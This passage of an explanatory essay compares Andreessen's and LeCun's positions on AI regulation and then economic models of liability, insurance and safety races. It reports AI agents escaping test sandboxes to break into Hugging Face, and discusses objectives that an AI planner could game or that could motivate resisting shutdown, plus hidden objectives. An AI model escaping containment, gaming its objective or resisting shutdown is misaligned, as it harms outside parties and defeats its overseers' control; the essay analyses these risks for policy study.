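Andreessen also thinks that "alignment" is largely a new name for censorship. He watched governments and activists press social media companies to remove more and more speech, and he expects the same groups to decide what AI may output. He accepts that any platform will have some restrictions, such as those on child pornography and incitement to violence, but says that a system for restricting the worst material always expands. He may well be right about speech, but a rule that stops a model from breaking into other people's servers has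 little to do with speech, and he treats the two as one subject.

### Jobs and inequality

Andreessen also expects AI to create jobs. He says the fear of mass unemployment assumes a fixed amount of work. When machines make a product cheaper, customers spend the money they save on other things, which somebody has to make. He notes that in late 2019, after twenty years of panic about outsourcing and then automation, the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before.

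The NonZero Newsletter replied that the worldwide number of jobs is the wrong statistic, because people who worried about outsourcing thought that jobs would move from America to China. If jobs did move, the worldwide total could still rise while American factory towns emptied.

A harder problem arises if AI can do everything. The manifesto appeals to David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which holds that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from other people. Andreessen says this guarantees high employment at any level of technology, but it does not guarantee good wages. Suppose an AI can do an hour of an accountant's work for a dollar. The accountant can still find work, but nobody will pay her much more than a dollar an hour for accounting. Andreessen would reply that prices will collapse as well, so a dollar will buy a great deal. That might be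 true of software and manufactured goods, but it is less obviously true of housing, which he names as one of the sectors where technology has been slowest to arrive.

He gives a similar answer on inequality, arguing that the owner of a technology gets rich by selling it to as many people as possible, so everybody ends up with it. His example is Elon Musk, who began by selling an expensive sports car, moved on to cheaper cars, and became the richest man in the world. The example supports the claim that technology spreads, but not that wealth spreads with it.

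### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen takes his explanation of why the panic turns into law from the economist Bruce Yandle, who published it in 1983. Yandle's example was laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking on Sunday was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because their legal competitors had to close one day a week. The two groups did not need to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers had money to spend on keeping it. Yandle claimed that regulation tends to last when it has both kinds of supporter.

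Andreessen moves the example to national Prohibition in the 1920s and then applies it to AI. The Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI is dangerous. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source competitors. He said on a podcast, as reported by Fortune (2023), that "big companies basically want a government-protected cartel", with a barrier high enough that nobody could enter the business without fleets of lawyers. He also claims that the bootleggers often get what they want and the Baptists do not, which Yandle's theory does not require.

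Andreessen uses banking as evidence. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to deal with banks that were too big to fail, and Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010. The same banks are now much larger, so Andreessen concludes that they captured the law. But some of that growth came before the law. JPMorgan Chase bought Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual in 2008, and Wells Fargo agreed to buy Wachovia the same year. Bank size is also not the only measure of whether the law worked. Dodd-Frank required large banks to pass regular stress tests, which check whether they could survive a severe recession, so the law could entrench big banks and still make them less likely to collapse.

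Yandle's theory helps explain who supports a rule and why it takes the form it does, but not whether it does any good. Whether it is reasonable to suspect a proposed AI rule of protecting large companies from competition depends on how the rule works. The suspicion is reasonable if the rule requires a licence that only five companies can afford, but less so if it exempts small developers, because the large companies then bear a burden that their smaller rivals escape.

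The theory also applies to campaigns against regulation, which have both sincere believers, including most of e/acc, and investors who stand to gain. Andreessen says that anyone who draws a salary or a grant for spreading fear of AI is probably a bootlegger. By that standard, he is one himself. According to Silicon Republic's *A16z’s Marc Andreessen speaks out against AI doomer cults*, his firm had already invested in Character.AI, Hippocratic AI, Ambient.AI and Coactive. In a more recent interview transcribed by Versolexis, the host says the firm manages over $90 billion. Jacobs was struck that Andreessen attacks so many people's motives without mentioning his own.

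None of this makes Andreessen wrong, and he says himself that people's arguments deserve an answer on the merits, not just an attack on their motives. Motives matter mainly when readers have to take somebody's word for something. Readers can check for themselves whether a licence would exclude start-ups, but they would have to trust Andreessen's assurance that AI has no chance of escaping control. His investments are a reason to want a second opinion on that, just as Anthropic's revenue is a reason to want one when Anthropic recommends a rule. Motives also do not predict opinions very well, since Point Nine is a venture firm too and its rejoinder took the other side.

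### Existing law and defensive AI

Andreessen agrees with one common fear, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. He thinks a ban would be useless because AI is only mathematics and code and has already spread everywhere, so stopping it would take a world government that monitored every computer. He recommends two other remedies.

One safeguard Andreessen points to is existing law. Hacking the Pentagon, robbing a bank and making a bioweapon are all crimes. He says he does not know of a single proposed bad use of AI that is still legal, and that if somebody finds one, legislators can ban that use. This is close to application-level regulation, and it is probably the point in the two essays where his view is nearest to LeCun's.

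Criminal law works best on people who intend a crime and fear getting caught. It is less useful when an AI agent does something that both its developer and its user wanted to prevent. Civil liability can cover some of those cases. Parents whose teenage children died have sued Character.AI, an a16z investment, under ordinary negligence and product liability law, so Andreessen is right that courts do not always need an AI statute. But a lawsuit begins after somebody has been hurt, and compensation afterwards is an inadequate answer to a bioweapon that might kill millions.

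Andreessen knows this, so he also proposes using AI to prevent harm. The same abilities that help an attacker find a weakness in a network can help its owner find and repair it first. He wants major efforts to use AI in cyberdefence, biological defence and hunting terrorists. He also wants digital signatures that let people prove a video is real.

Buterin builds his alternative, d/acc, on this idea. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential, and he thinks society should speed up some technologies more than others. One of his examples is cleaner indoor air, which would slow every airborne disease, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Another is the ability to produce a nasal-spray vaccine within a month of a new virus appearing, which would reduce a country's need for lockdowns. He also includes more secure phones and browsers, which would make hacking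 harder for everyone. These technologies protect people without requiring anybody to decide who the bad people are, which ought to appeal to an opponent of central control.

Buterin disagrees with Andreessen about whether markets will produce defensive technologies. Clean air in an office protects visitors who do not pay the rent, so the landlord will buy too little of it. Buterin thinks that maximising profit will not automatically lead in the right direction, and that people have to choose it. He also doubts that defence is enough against an AI more intelligent than its opponents. By January 2025 he was proposing liability rules as a first step and, if those proved too weak, a way to pause the world's largest computers. According to Bitcoinist, the chips would need fresh signatures every week from several international bodies, and withholding the signatures could cut global computing power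 by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Andreessen would presumably regard this as the world government he warned about. Buterin wants it available for an emergency, and would spread the power to use it among several bodies.

### The race with China

Andreessen says the greatest danger is that China will win the AI race. He argues that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a means of controlling its population and intends to spread that system of control through the telecoms networks, loans and apps it provides abroad. If the United States slows down out of fear, he warns, China will set the terms. He proposes adopting Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy of "We win, they lose."

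In late 2026 the strongest models are American, and the best downloadable models are Chinese and some months behind. American companies are ahead after three more years of fast and mostly unregulated development, which supports Andreessen up to a point. Their lead would not survive a long pause that only America observed, so his argument is good against a unilateral moratorium. It is fairly poor against a testing requirement, because American companies could run a 30-day safety test and still release first.

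America's lead over China in AI also depends partly on a government restriction. The US government has limited the sale of advanced chips to China since 2022, although chip companies want to sell them there. In November 2026 it extended the limits to overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese firms. With a free market in chips, the lead would probably be smaller.

China regulates its own AI companies. Since August 2023 it has required public chatbots to pass security assessments and follow the state's political line, yet Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the leading ones.

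Patel accepted that a Chinese victory would be bad, but largely because he expected China to ignore alignment. If so, an American company that also ignores it would not be much better, because neither country wins by building an AI it can't control. Patel may have underrated Beijing, since a government that wants obedient citizens would probably want its AI to obey it too. In that case the danger would be a well-controlled AI serving the Party, as Andreessen feared, and alignment research would do nothing to prevent that.

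### The five-part plan

The June essay ends with what Andreessen calls a simple plan:

1. Big AI companies should be free to build AI as fast and aggressively as they can, but not to achieve regulatory capture or set up a cartel under government protection.
2. Start-ups should have the same freedom. They should face no government-protected rivals and get no government assistance.
3. Open-source AI should spread and compete freely, with no regulatory barriers at all.
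4. Governments should work with the private sector to use AI for society's defence, against criminals and also against problems like disease, malnutrition and climate change.
5. The private sector, scientists and governments should together drive American and Western AI to global dominance, including inside China.

Andreessen's plan does not include industry self-regulation. He does not ask companies to test their models, publish a safety framework or submit to a joint body. Companies may do these things voluntarily, since he says only that they should be allowed to go fast. But a joint body in which the largest companies wrote rules for the whole industry would look very much like the cartel he wants to prevent.

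Andreessen's plan also needs more government than its reputation suggests. Two of its five parts give governments a role, and the first needs somebody to stop the big companies from forming a cartel. The manifesto says that markets prevent monopolies by themselves. Buterin doubts this because of his experience at Ethereum, where one program, Prysm, once ran more than 70% of an important part of the network. Its share fell below 45% only because people worked to reduce it. He expects AI to be harder to balance, because a system that can improve itself might get further and further ahead of the others.

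But Andreessen and Buterin both fear an AI monopoly, and Buterin's audience apparently does too. In November 2023 Buterin ran nine small online polls that asked whether people would rather have one organisation control advanced AI for ten years or have everyone wait ten years for it. Waiting won all nine, whether the organisation was a company, a government or an international body. The respondents were mostly Buterin's followers, so the results don't represent anyone else's views. They shared Andreessen's concern about monopoly but preferred delay, the remedy he likes least.

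The third and fifth parts of the plan are in tension. If American companies release their best models openly, Chinese laboratories can download them and build on them. Americans can likewise build on Chinese open-weight models, which are popular. Andreessen could reply that an open American model spreads American influence and benefits students everywhere, and both claims are probably true. But anyone who believes that a Chinese victory is the greatest risk needs to explain why a rule against giving China the most capable models would be worse than releasing them openly.

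### What Andreessen has said since

Andreessen has not changed his conclusion. His firm, a16z, has since reissued *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), in which he says that open markets, not regulation, should shape AI. In *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), a conversation from May, he still expects the long-term effects to be overwhelmingly positive. Much as he did in 2023, he describes AI as a layer that adds to human thinking rather than a replacement for workers, although the public he is answering has become more afraid of automation and surveillance.

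In 2023 Andreessen was attacking regulation from outside the government. By late 2025, according to NonZero Newsletter's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?*, accelerationists were in charge of Washington's AI policy, and Trump was considering an order to punish states that passed their own AI laws. Such an order would be hard to reconcile with Andreessen's objection to central control.

He has also become more cautious about speed. The June essay predicted that AI would accelerate "very quickly from here – if we let it". In April 2026, in a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs*, he argued that utopians and doomers both expect change to come too fast, because the world's 8 billion people have messy lives and institutions. If he is right, the fear of sudden mass unemployment looks weaker, but so does his own claim that delaying AI causes deaths. If hospitals take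 ten years to adopt a new tool, most of the patients' wait comes from the hospitals, so a six-month delay to the next model may cause far fewer deaths than the manifesto implies.

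## LeCun's argument for regulating uses and not research

Yann LeCun agrees with Andreessen that warnings about AI help large companies get rules that suit them. But he argues from machine learning, not economics, and he wants governments to regulate AI products. He thinks today's large language models (LLMs), which write by predicting the next word, will not lead to human-level intelligence. He thinks the systems that eventually get there will have a different design, and that engineers can build them to obey objectives and limits. Since nobody has built them yet, he compares writing safety rules for them now to regulating aviation before modern aircraft existed. He also argues that rules on today's models would mainly help a few companies, which would then control most of the information people receive. He therefore wants governments to leave research alone and let developers publish their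 models.

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which raised $1 billion in March 2026 from investors including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos, according to Observer's *Yann LeCun’s Paris A.I. Startup AMI Labs Raises Record $1B Seed Round* (2026). He therefore has a financial interest in LLMs reaching a limit, but he believed they would well before he had the company.

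### Why he thinks language models fall short

LeCun uses LLMs himself and calls them a dead end only as a route to human-level intelligence. In a July 2025 conversation transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he said they lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, and the ability to reason and plan.

His main technical reason is that nobody knows how to give every possible next frame of a video a probability, as an LLM does for every possible next word. A language has a limited number of words, but there are far too many possible frames. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation in the journal Daedalus, LeCun points out that scientists get round this problem by ignoring detail. The law that relates a gas's pressure to its temperature, for example, leaves out the positions of individual molecules. He wants AI to learn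 simplifications like this from video and other sensor data.

LeCun has made several forecasts on this basis. In July 2025 he said that even getting on a good path to human-level intelligence would take at least five years, and probably more. That October he predicted that LLMs would be outdated within five years, according to Sim's *세계 4대 AI 석학의 충고… “LLM, 5년 내 구식 된다”*. In June 2026 he ruled out a "country of geniuses in a data center" for the following year, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026).

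Events in 2026 count against part of LeCun's argument. In a speech at the UN's Open Source Week, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he said LLMs are smart only in coding and mathematics, where they "can invent new things a little bit". AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so "a little bit" was a large underestimate. His explanation for why LLMs do better in these two fields still looks right. Computers can check proofs and programs automatically, so models can train on reliable feedback, which isn't available in most other fields.

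LeCun's claims about AI's limits in the physical world are better supported. In October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can, and that no car can drive itself everywhere (The Korea Times, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026). Driverless taxis carry passengers, but only in limited areas.

It is hard to say what would prove LeCun wrong. He said in 2025 that whatever reaches human-level intelligence will be too different to call an LLM, and he told Manyika that systems which generate many answers and pick the best are no longer "pure" LLMs. That may be a sensible way to classify architectures, but a regulator needs to know what a system can do. The exception he allows is also awkward for safety, because breaking into a computer network is largely a coding task and doesn't require physical skills like loading a dishwasher.

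### How an objective-driven system would work

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes the six parts of the alternative LeCun published that year. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts the outcome, and a cost module scores it. A short-term memory keeps track of states and costs, and a configurator sets up the other parts for the task. The actor keeps adjusting its plan to lower the predicted cost, carries out the first action of the best plan, and starts again.

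In simplified notation, the system chooses actions a₁, …, a_T to minimise

C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T), where s_t = P(s_{t−1}, a_t)

Here s_t is the predicted state of the world at step t, P is the world model and C is the cost. A guardrail is either a very large cost for certain states or a ban on any plan that leads to them.

Suppose a kitchen robot has to carry a knife to the sink. One route takes 10 seconds and passes close to a child, and the other takes 25 seconds. If the robot is set only to minimize time, it takes the short route. If a guardrail forbids bringing the knife within a metre of anyone, the planner rejects that route before the robot moves.

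The world model would be a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One neural network turns a piece of video into an abstract summary, another does the same for the next piece, and a third learns to predict the second summary from the first. The networks could make prediction perfect but useless by giving every video the same summary, so the training also rewards summaries that carry a lot of information. Engineers could stack several JEPAs to plan at different levels. The top level might plan how to make crêpes, and the lowest would control the cook's hands millisecond by millisecond.

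LeCun expects such systems to be controllable because the objective is a separate component, and the system can act only by searching for plans that satisfy it. With an LLM, users state what they want in a prompt, and whether the model complies depends on its training. Part of the cost module in LeCun's design, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired, so the system cannot change it through learning. A trainable part, the critic, estimates future costs. The essay *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* adds that explicit planning with a separate world model would make the system easier to interpret. An engineer might be able to see what the system plans to do before it acts.

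### What to put in the cost module

LeCun calls this "safe by construction", but in the same conversation he admits that designing the objectives and guardrails is "not a solved problem". Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks designing them is most of the problem. He argues in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that nobody knows what code would give such a system kind or obedient motives. LeCun's paper suggested including drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes replies that any of these could give an AI a reason to resist being switched off.

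Byrnes tries to fill in the missing part. Suppose people label videos by how happy the humans in them look, and engineers train a network on the labels and freeze it inside the cost module. The AI could then get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin, or by making videos with odd textures that fool the network.

Planning makes such errors more dangerous. Suppose one plan in every 100,000 is harmful but wrongly gets a near-perfect score from the cost module. A robot that picked a plan at random would almost never choose such a plan. But a planner that searches a million plans for the best score will find about ten of them and will probably choose one, because few harmless plans score as well.

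The guardrail can also fail because another part of the system is wrong. If the kitchen robot's cameras miss the child, its plan satisfies the guardrail and the child still gets hurt. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) concludes that accurate prediction is not enough to show that such a system is safe, because errors in memory, evaluation or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions.

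LeCun has two replies. He gave the first in a 2023 conversation with Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, transcribed in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. He said that people smart enough to build a superintelligence would very likely be smart enough to give it good objectives. This reply is weak because intelligent people often set bad objectives. For example, managers at the bank Wells Fargo set sales targets that led staff to open millions of accounts customers had not asked for.

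LeCun's better reply is that progress will be gradual. He expects engineers to build systems about as capable as a rat or a cat before they build one as capable as a person, and to learn from mistakes while those mistakes do little harm. Most engineering gets safer this way. The approach works less well if a more capable system finds plans that a rat-level system could not have found, because the earlier tests would not have covered them.

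### Technology and application

Ng (2023), in *Keep Open Source Free!*, draws a distinction similar to LeCun's, between technology and applications. He counts a foundation model, a general-purpose model that others build on, as technology. He counts a website that uses the model to offer a chat service, or a medical device that uses it to talk to patients, as an application. He wants good regulation of applications, and he praised the European Union's AI Act for addressing software that sorts job applications or predicts crime, but he objected to its reporting requirements for developers of foundation models.

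The distinction makes sense because the same model can write poems or advise on chemotherapy, and a regulator has to know the use to judge how reliable the model must be. But LeCun and Ng don't seem to draw the line in the same place. LeCun told Ng that GPT-4 was "product development", not research, and that governments should intervene if a product endangers public safety, as they do with drugs and aircraft. By that reasoning, a government could require safety tests on a frontier model before a company sells access to it, which Ng would presumably call regulating the technology.

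The aviation comparison has a similar difficulty. LeCun told the Financial Times in October 2023 that regulating AI research was like regulating aviation before modern aircraft existed, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. In July 2025 he said an AI system was about as likely to do something dangerous as your next flight is to blow up. His interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, objected that aviation is one of the most heavily regulated industries in the world. LeCun answered that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance also needs testing and official approval, but that chatbots do not, since their risk of major harm is small.

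That answer is consistent, but it rests on an estimate of the risk, so it could change. The "too early" argument also holds only for a time. By LeCun's shortest estimate, we would be on a good path to human-level AI in 2030, and laws can take years to apply. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025.

### Control of information

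LeCun's greatest fear is that a few companies will control what everyone knows. In his UN speech he predicted that we would soon get almost all our information through AI assistants in phones and smart glasses. He said that every AI system is biased in some way, so if all the assistants come from a handful of American and Chinese companies, those companies' biases will shape the world's culture and politics. He wants a wide choice of assistants for the same reason that people in democracies want a wide choice of newspapers.

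Most countries cannot afford to build a leading LLM, so LeCun wants them to share one. He is chief science adviser to Project Tapestry, in which each participant would train a common model on its own computers. Participants would exchange the model's learned parameters but not their data. Anyone could then adapt the model to a particular language or set of values. He expects market forces to favor this approach, because open software already replaced expensive proprietary systems for running the internet.

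The concern about concentrated control is the strongest part of LeCun's case. It does not depend on his forecast about LLMs, because if they turn out to be far more capable than he expects, whoever controls them will have even more influence. But regulation is only one possible cause of concentration. Training a leading model costs so much that a few companies might dominate without any regulation, and they can stop publishing their models at any time. LeCun says he tried to persuade Meta's leadership to play an important role in a shared global model, and that it "didn't quite fly".

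He has also kept up his charge of regulatory capture. In November 2026 he wrote that Amodei had always hyped the dangers "so that open models would be made illegal". *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) also reports Anthropic's reply that it never sought a ban. A rule could make open models illegal without anyone intending it. For example, if the law made developers monitor every user, nobody could legally publish a model's weights (its trained parameters). Requiring developers to test a model before publishing it would be a much smaller burden and would preserve most of the diversity LeCun wants.

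### Harm before there is a product

Critics including Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, reply that some harms arise before any product exists. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, began in a test, so a regulator who inspected only products would have had no product to examine.

LeCun answered this in an interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He said OpenAI's agents did exactly what they had been asked to do, and blamed the company for "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain a test. He called such incidents "totally preventable".

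LeCun may well be right about the sandboxes. But if better containment would have prevented the break-in, that is a reason to require it, and such a rule would apply to research. Hugging Face can sue afterwards, which gives companies some incentive to be careful. Apart from that, LeCun's scheme leaves containment to the company's judgement, so in practice it relies on industry self-regulation until there is a product to regulate.

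Ng has already accepted the principle behind a containment rule. In 2023 he told LeCun that he agreed almost entirely about not regulating technology, but he made an exception for the containment of certain DNA experiments. Scientists had agreed on that containment at Asilomar, California, in 1975 because a new disease could escape from a laboratory. Ng saw no realistic risk of AI escaping, but he was thinking of an AI that outwits billions of people. OpenAI's agents did far less than that, but they did get out of a laboratory and harm somebody else, which is the kind of danger that led Ng to make his exception.

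A company can also use an unreleased model to build the next one. Amodei worries that AI will soon develop its own successors, and in September he said that slowing down for "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Korea Times' *Seoul must weigh in on AI risks* (2026). LeCun told the UN that self-improvement hardly applies outside coding and mathematics. But AI research is mostly writing code and running experiments that produce a score, so it may be one of the fields where self-improvement works best. LeCun would say that the missing ideas are conceptual and no automatic check can recognise them. If he is right, AI could speed up the engineering enormously without finding a new paradigm.

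Rules on products also do nothing to stop someone from stealing a model's weights. The thief can then run the model without seeking approval and without the safeguards the company planned for its product. This matters only if some models are too dangerous to publish, which LeCun has at times accepted.

### Releasing a model for good

In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), LeCun told the Senate intelligence committee on Meta's behalf that open models let many more people find and fix weaknesses, but that not every model "can or should" be open. When Thompson later asked him for evidence that openness makes AI safer, LeCun cited the record of open-source software and the many academic safety studies that would have been impossible without access to a model's weights.

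The second point is right, and outside researchers would know much less about AI without open-weight models. The comparison with software is weaker. When somebody finds a flaw in Linux, developers publish a fix and users install it. If an open-weight model turns out to be able to help with a cyberattack, the developer can publish a safer version, but an attacker will keep the old one. As Amodei told Congress in 2023, a company that has released a model's weights cannot monitor their use or take them back.

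This conflicts with LeCun's own account of how technology becomes safe. He told Ng that developers should try a product on a small scale, watch for real harm, and stop deploying it if they find any. That is good advice for a chatbot that a company runs on its servers and can switch off, but it doesn't work for model weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

A partial answer, which LeCun does not give, is that the best open models are some months behind the best closed ones, so people get some experience with each level of ability while a company can still switch the model off. But this helps only if someone tests the closed models for dangerous abilities and can delay an open release if they find any, which would be a rule on models rather than on uses.

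LeCun likens restrictions on AI to the Ottoman Empire's ban on the printing press, though historians dispute the extent to which such a ban existed. He admits that printing contributed to a couple of centuries of religious war in Europe but thinks printing was well worth it, and most people would agree. However, an AI agent can carry out an attack itself, whereas a book can cause harm only if a reader is willing to act on it.

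LeCun also told the Lex Fridman Podcast, in *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, that people are fundamentally good and that many doomers don't believe it. He may be right about nearly everybody, but if a billion people have access to a powerful model and one in a million wants to do serious harm, that is a thousand people. How much harm they could do depends on what the model lets them do, and LeCun thinks the dangers from hacking and bioweapons are "very widely overstated".

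### Where LeCun and Andreessen differ

LeCun and Andreessen both want the law to deal with harmful uses of AI and to leave laboratories and open models free of AI-specific rules. Both also think poorly of arguments that AI could cause human extinction. But Andreessen dismisses the idea of a machine with goals, while LeCun is trying to build one and expects machines to surpass people in every domain.

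LeCun and Andreessen disagree more about markets. LeCun wants a mix of "human creativity, democracy, market forces, and product regulation" to drive AI, in the words of The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*. He thinks an official agency should make sure products are safe, as one does for aircraft. In his 2023 testimony he also called the White House's voluntary commitments on AI safety "a critical step", while Andreessen attacks that kind of corporate responsibility in his manifesto.

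LeCun is less confident than Andreessen about jobs. According to Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’*, he attacked Amodei's forecast of mass unemployment and told people to listen to economists instead of AI researchers, himself included.

Andreessen and LeCun differ most over whether American AI should dominate the world, as Andreessen wants. LeCun took a similar position before senators in 2023, arguing that open models would keep the United States ahead and spread its values. But by 2026 he was telling the UN that it would be dangerous for everybody's information to come from American and Chinese companies. The dominance Andreessen wants would leave most other countries in the position LeCun warns them about.

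## Economic models of competition, liability and risk

Zuckerberg defends self-regulation by arguing that AI companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe. Economists have long studied when a company's incentives lead it to take enough care, and several have now modeled AI in particular. Their models leave out a great deal, and many of the numbers are illustrative, but they help show which facts determine whether those incentives are enough.

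### Why a company might restrain itself

The people who build a model usually know more about it than any official does. They can also change a safety rule in an afternoon, while a legislature may need years. And their company stands to lose customers if its products embarrass them.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a market in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. When the chatbot misbehaves, for example by giving a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency bears the cost. Both the agencies and the provider can pay for extra safety training. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, so competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. The provider may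 spend too little, because its fees capture only part of the value of its safety work. A legal minimum for safety raises safety in this model, but a strict one cuts profits and might drive the provider out of the market.

This supports the case for self-regulation, but only for everyday errors. Tsoy leaves out catastrophes, and the mechanism works because the business that suffers from an accident also pays for the model. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, similarly found that market forces reinforce legal discipline when a product hurts its buyers, but do much less when a catastrophe hurts strangers.

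Companies do have one selfish reason to worry about catastrophes. Trout compares a major AI accident to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which damaged the whole nuclear industry's reputation. A frontier AI company could therefore lose a lot from a rival's carelessness, so the companies have a reason to set up a joint body and inspect each other. But each company would also like the others to pay for the precautions.

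### Companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Courts can discourage a company from harming strangers by making it pay for their losses, but only up to the value of its assets. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses cases where the harm could exceed that value, such as when a utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof".

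Suppose an AI company worth $50 billion would earn $2 billion by releasing a model with a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm to other people. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company expects to lose only 1% of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion, so it releases the model.

The company also has too little reason to take precautions. If $1 billion of extra testing would halve the risk, the testing would save society $5 billion in expected harm. It would save the company only $0.25 billion, so the company skips it. In Shavell's terms, society wants the level of care x that minimises

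x + p(x)·ℓ

where p(x) is the chance of an accident and ℓ is the harm it does. A company with assets y, smaller than ℓ, minimises x + p(x)·y instead.

The example so far assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose the law requires a test that costs $0.4 billion and halves the risk. Under strict liability, the test would save the company only $0.25 billion, so the company wouldn't run it. Under negligence, a company that runs the test owes nothing, which saves it the full $0.5 billion, so it runs the test. Shavell concluded that the problem is less severe under negligence. However, the court has to know what proper care is, which is difficult with a new technology, and the careful company pays nothing towards the $5 billion of expected harm that remains.

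The outcome would also change if the company were worth $500 billion, because it would then expect to lose $5 billion and would hold the model back. Much of its value might be expected future profits, which victims could never collect but shareholders would still lose. So liability probably restrains large companies better than start-ups, which is a problem for anyone who wants start-ups to be free of AI-specific rules. Liability also offers no remedy for human extinction, since nobody would be left to sue.

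### Insurance and wider liability

A government could narrow this gap without licensing by requiring the company to insure itself against the full trillion dollars of harm. A fair premium would be $10 billion, so the company would not release the model for a gain of $2 billion. If the insurer could check that the company had done the extra testing, it could cut the premium by $5 billion, and the company would be willing to spend $1 billion on the tests.

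An insurer would probably not write a trillion-dollar policy, but a smaller one might be enough. The premium for $150 billion of cover would be $1.5 billion. With the $0.5 billion that the company already expects to lose, its total cost would be $2 billion, which cancels the gain.

This depends on the insurer being able to observe how careful the company is. Shavell showed that if it cannot, compulsory insurance can make the company less careful, because the insurer now pays for accidents. His example is a utility worth $200 million that has to buy a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. It might then cut back on inspections and staff training, since neither would change its premium. Insurers could have the same difficulty with AI companies, because it is easier to check whether a data centre has a lock than whether a model has hidden objectives.

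Even insurers who can observe precautions may not make them a priority. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), insurers and their clients sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers for limiting liability. There is evidence from cyber insurance that companies suppress investigation findings to avoid creating proof of negligence, so other companies cannot learn from their accidents.

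Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks a well-designed mandate could avoid most of these problems. It would cover only catastrophes, and a specialised insurer would serve a few major developers. Ideally the insurer would be a mutual, owned by the companies it insures. Each member would lose money if another caused a disaster, so each would want the mutual to inspect the others thoroughly. Trout would ban insurers that belong to a single client, since the client would only be insuring itself. The arrangement is a form of co-regulation, because the companies would police one another but the law would force them to join. Trout doesn't expect it to arise without government intervention.

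A simpler rule would let only companies with large assets build frontier models. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) warned that such requirements can exclude companies whose activities would be worthwhile. Large AI companies would presumably welcome this rule, which makes it prone to regulatory capture.

Courts could also hold a company's parent or major shareholders liable. Shavell thought this would reduce risk if those parties had money to lose and could control what the company did. But liability can discourage good products along with bad ones. Gans (2024) cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability, though nobody knows how many of the missing implants would have been safe.

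Shavell's list of remedies also includes direct safety regulation, which can work even when a company couldn't afford to pay for the harm it causes, but the regulator has to know what to require. He thought every remedy had flaws and that a combination would be best.

### A race that nobody wants to lose

In Shavell's model, a company takes too much risk because other people bear the harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed that companies might take too much risk even if they would lose everything in a disaster.

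In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI. Here e measures enmity: if e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

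Suppose first that nobody knows anybody's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at

s = μ/(e·n)

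or at full safety if this is more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. A single team with no rivals would choose full safety.

Armstrong and his colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

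| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
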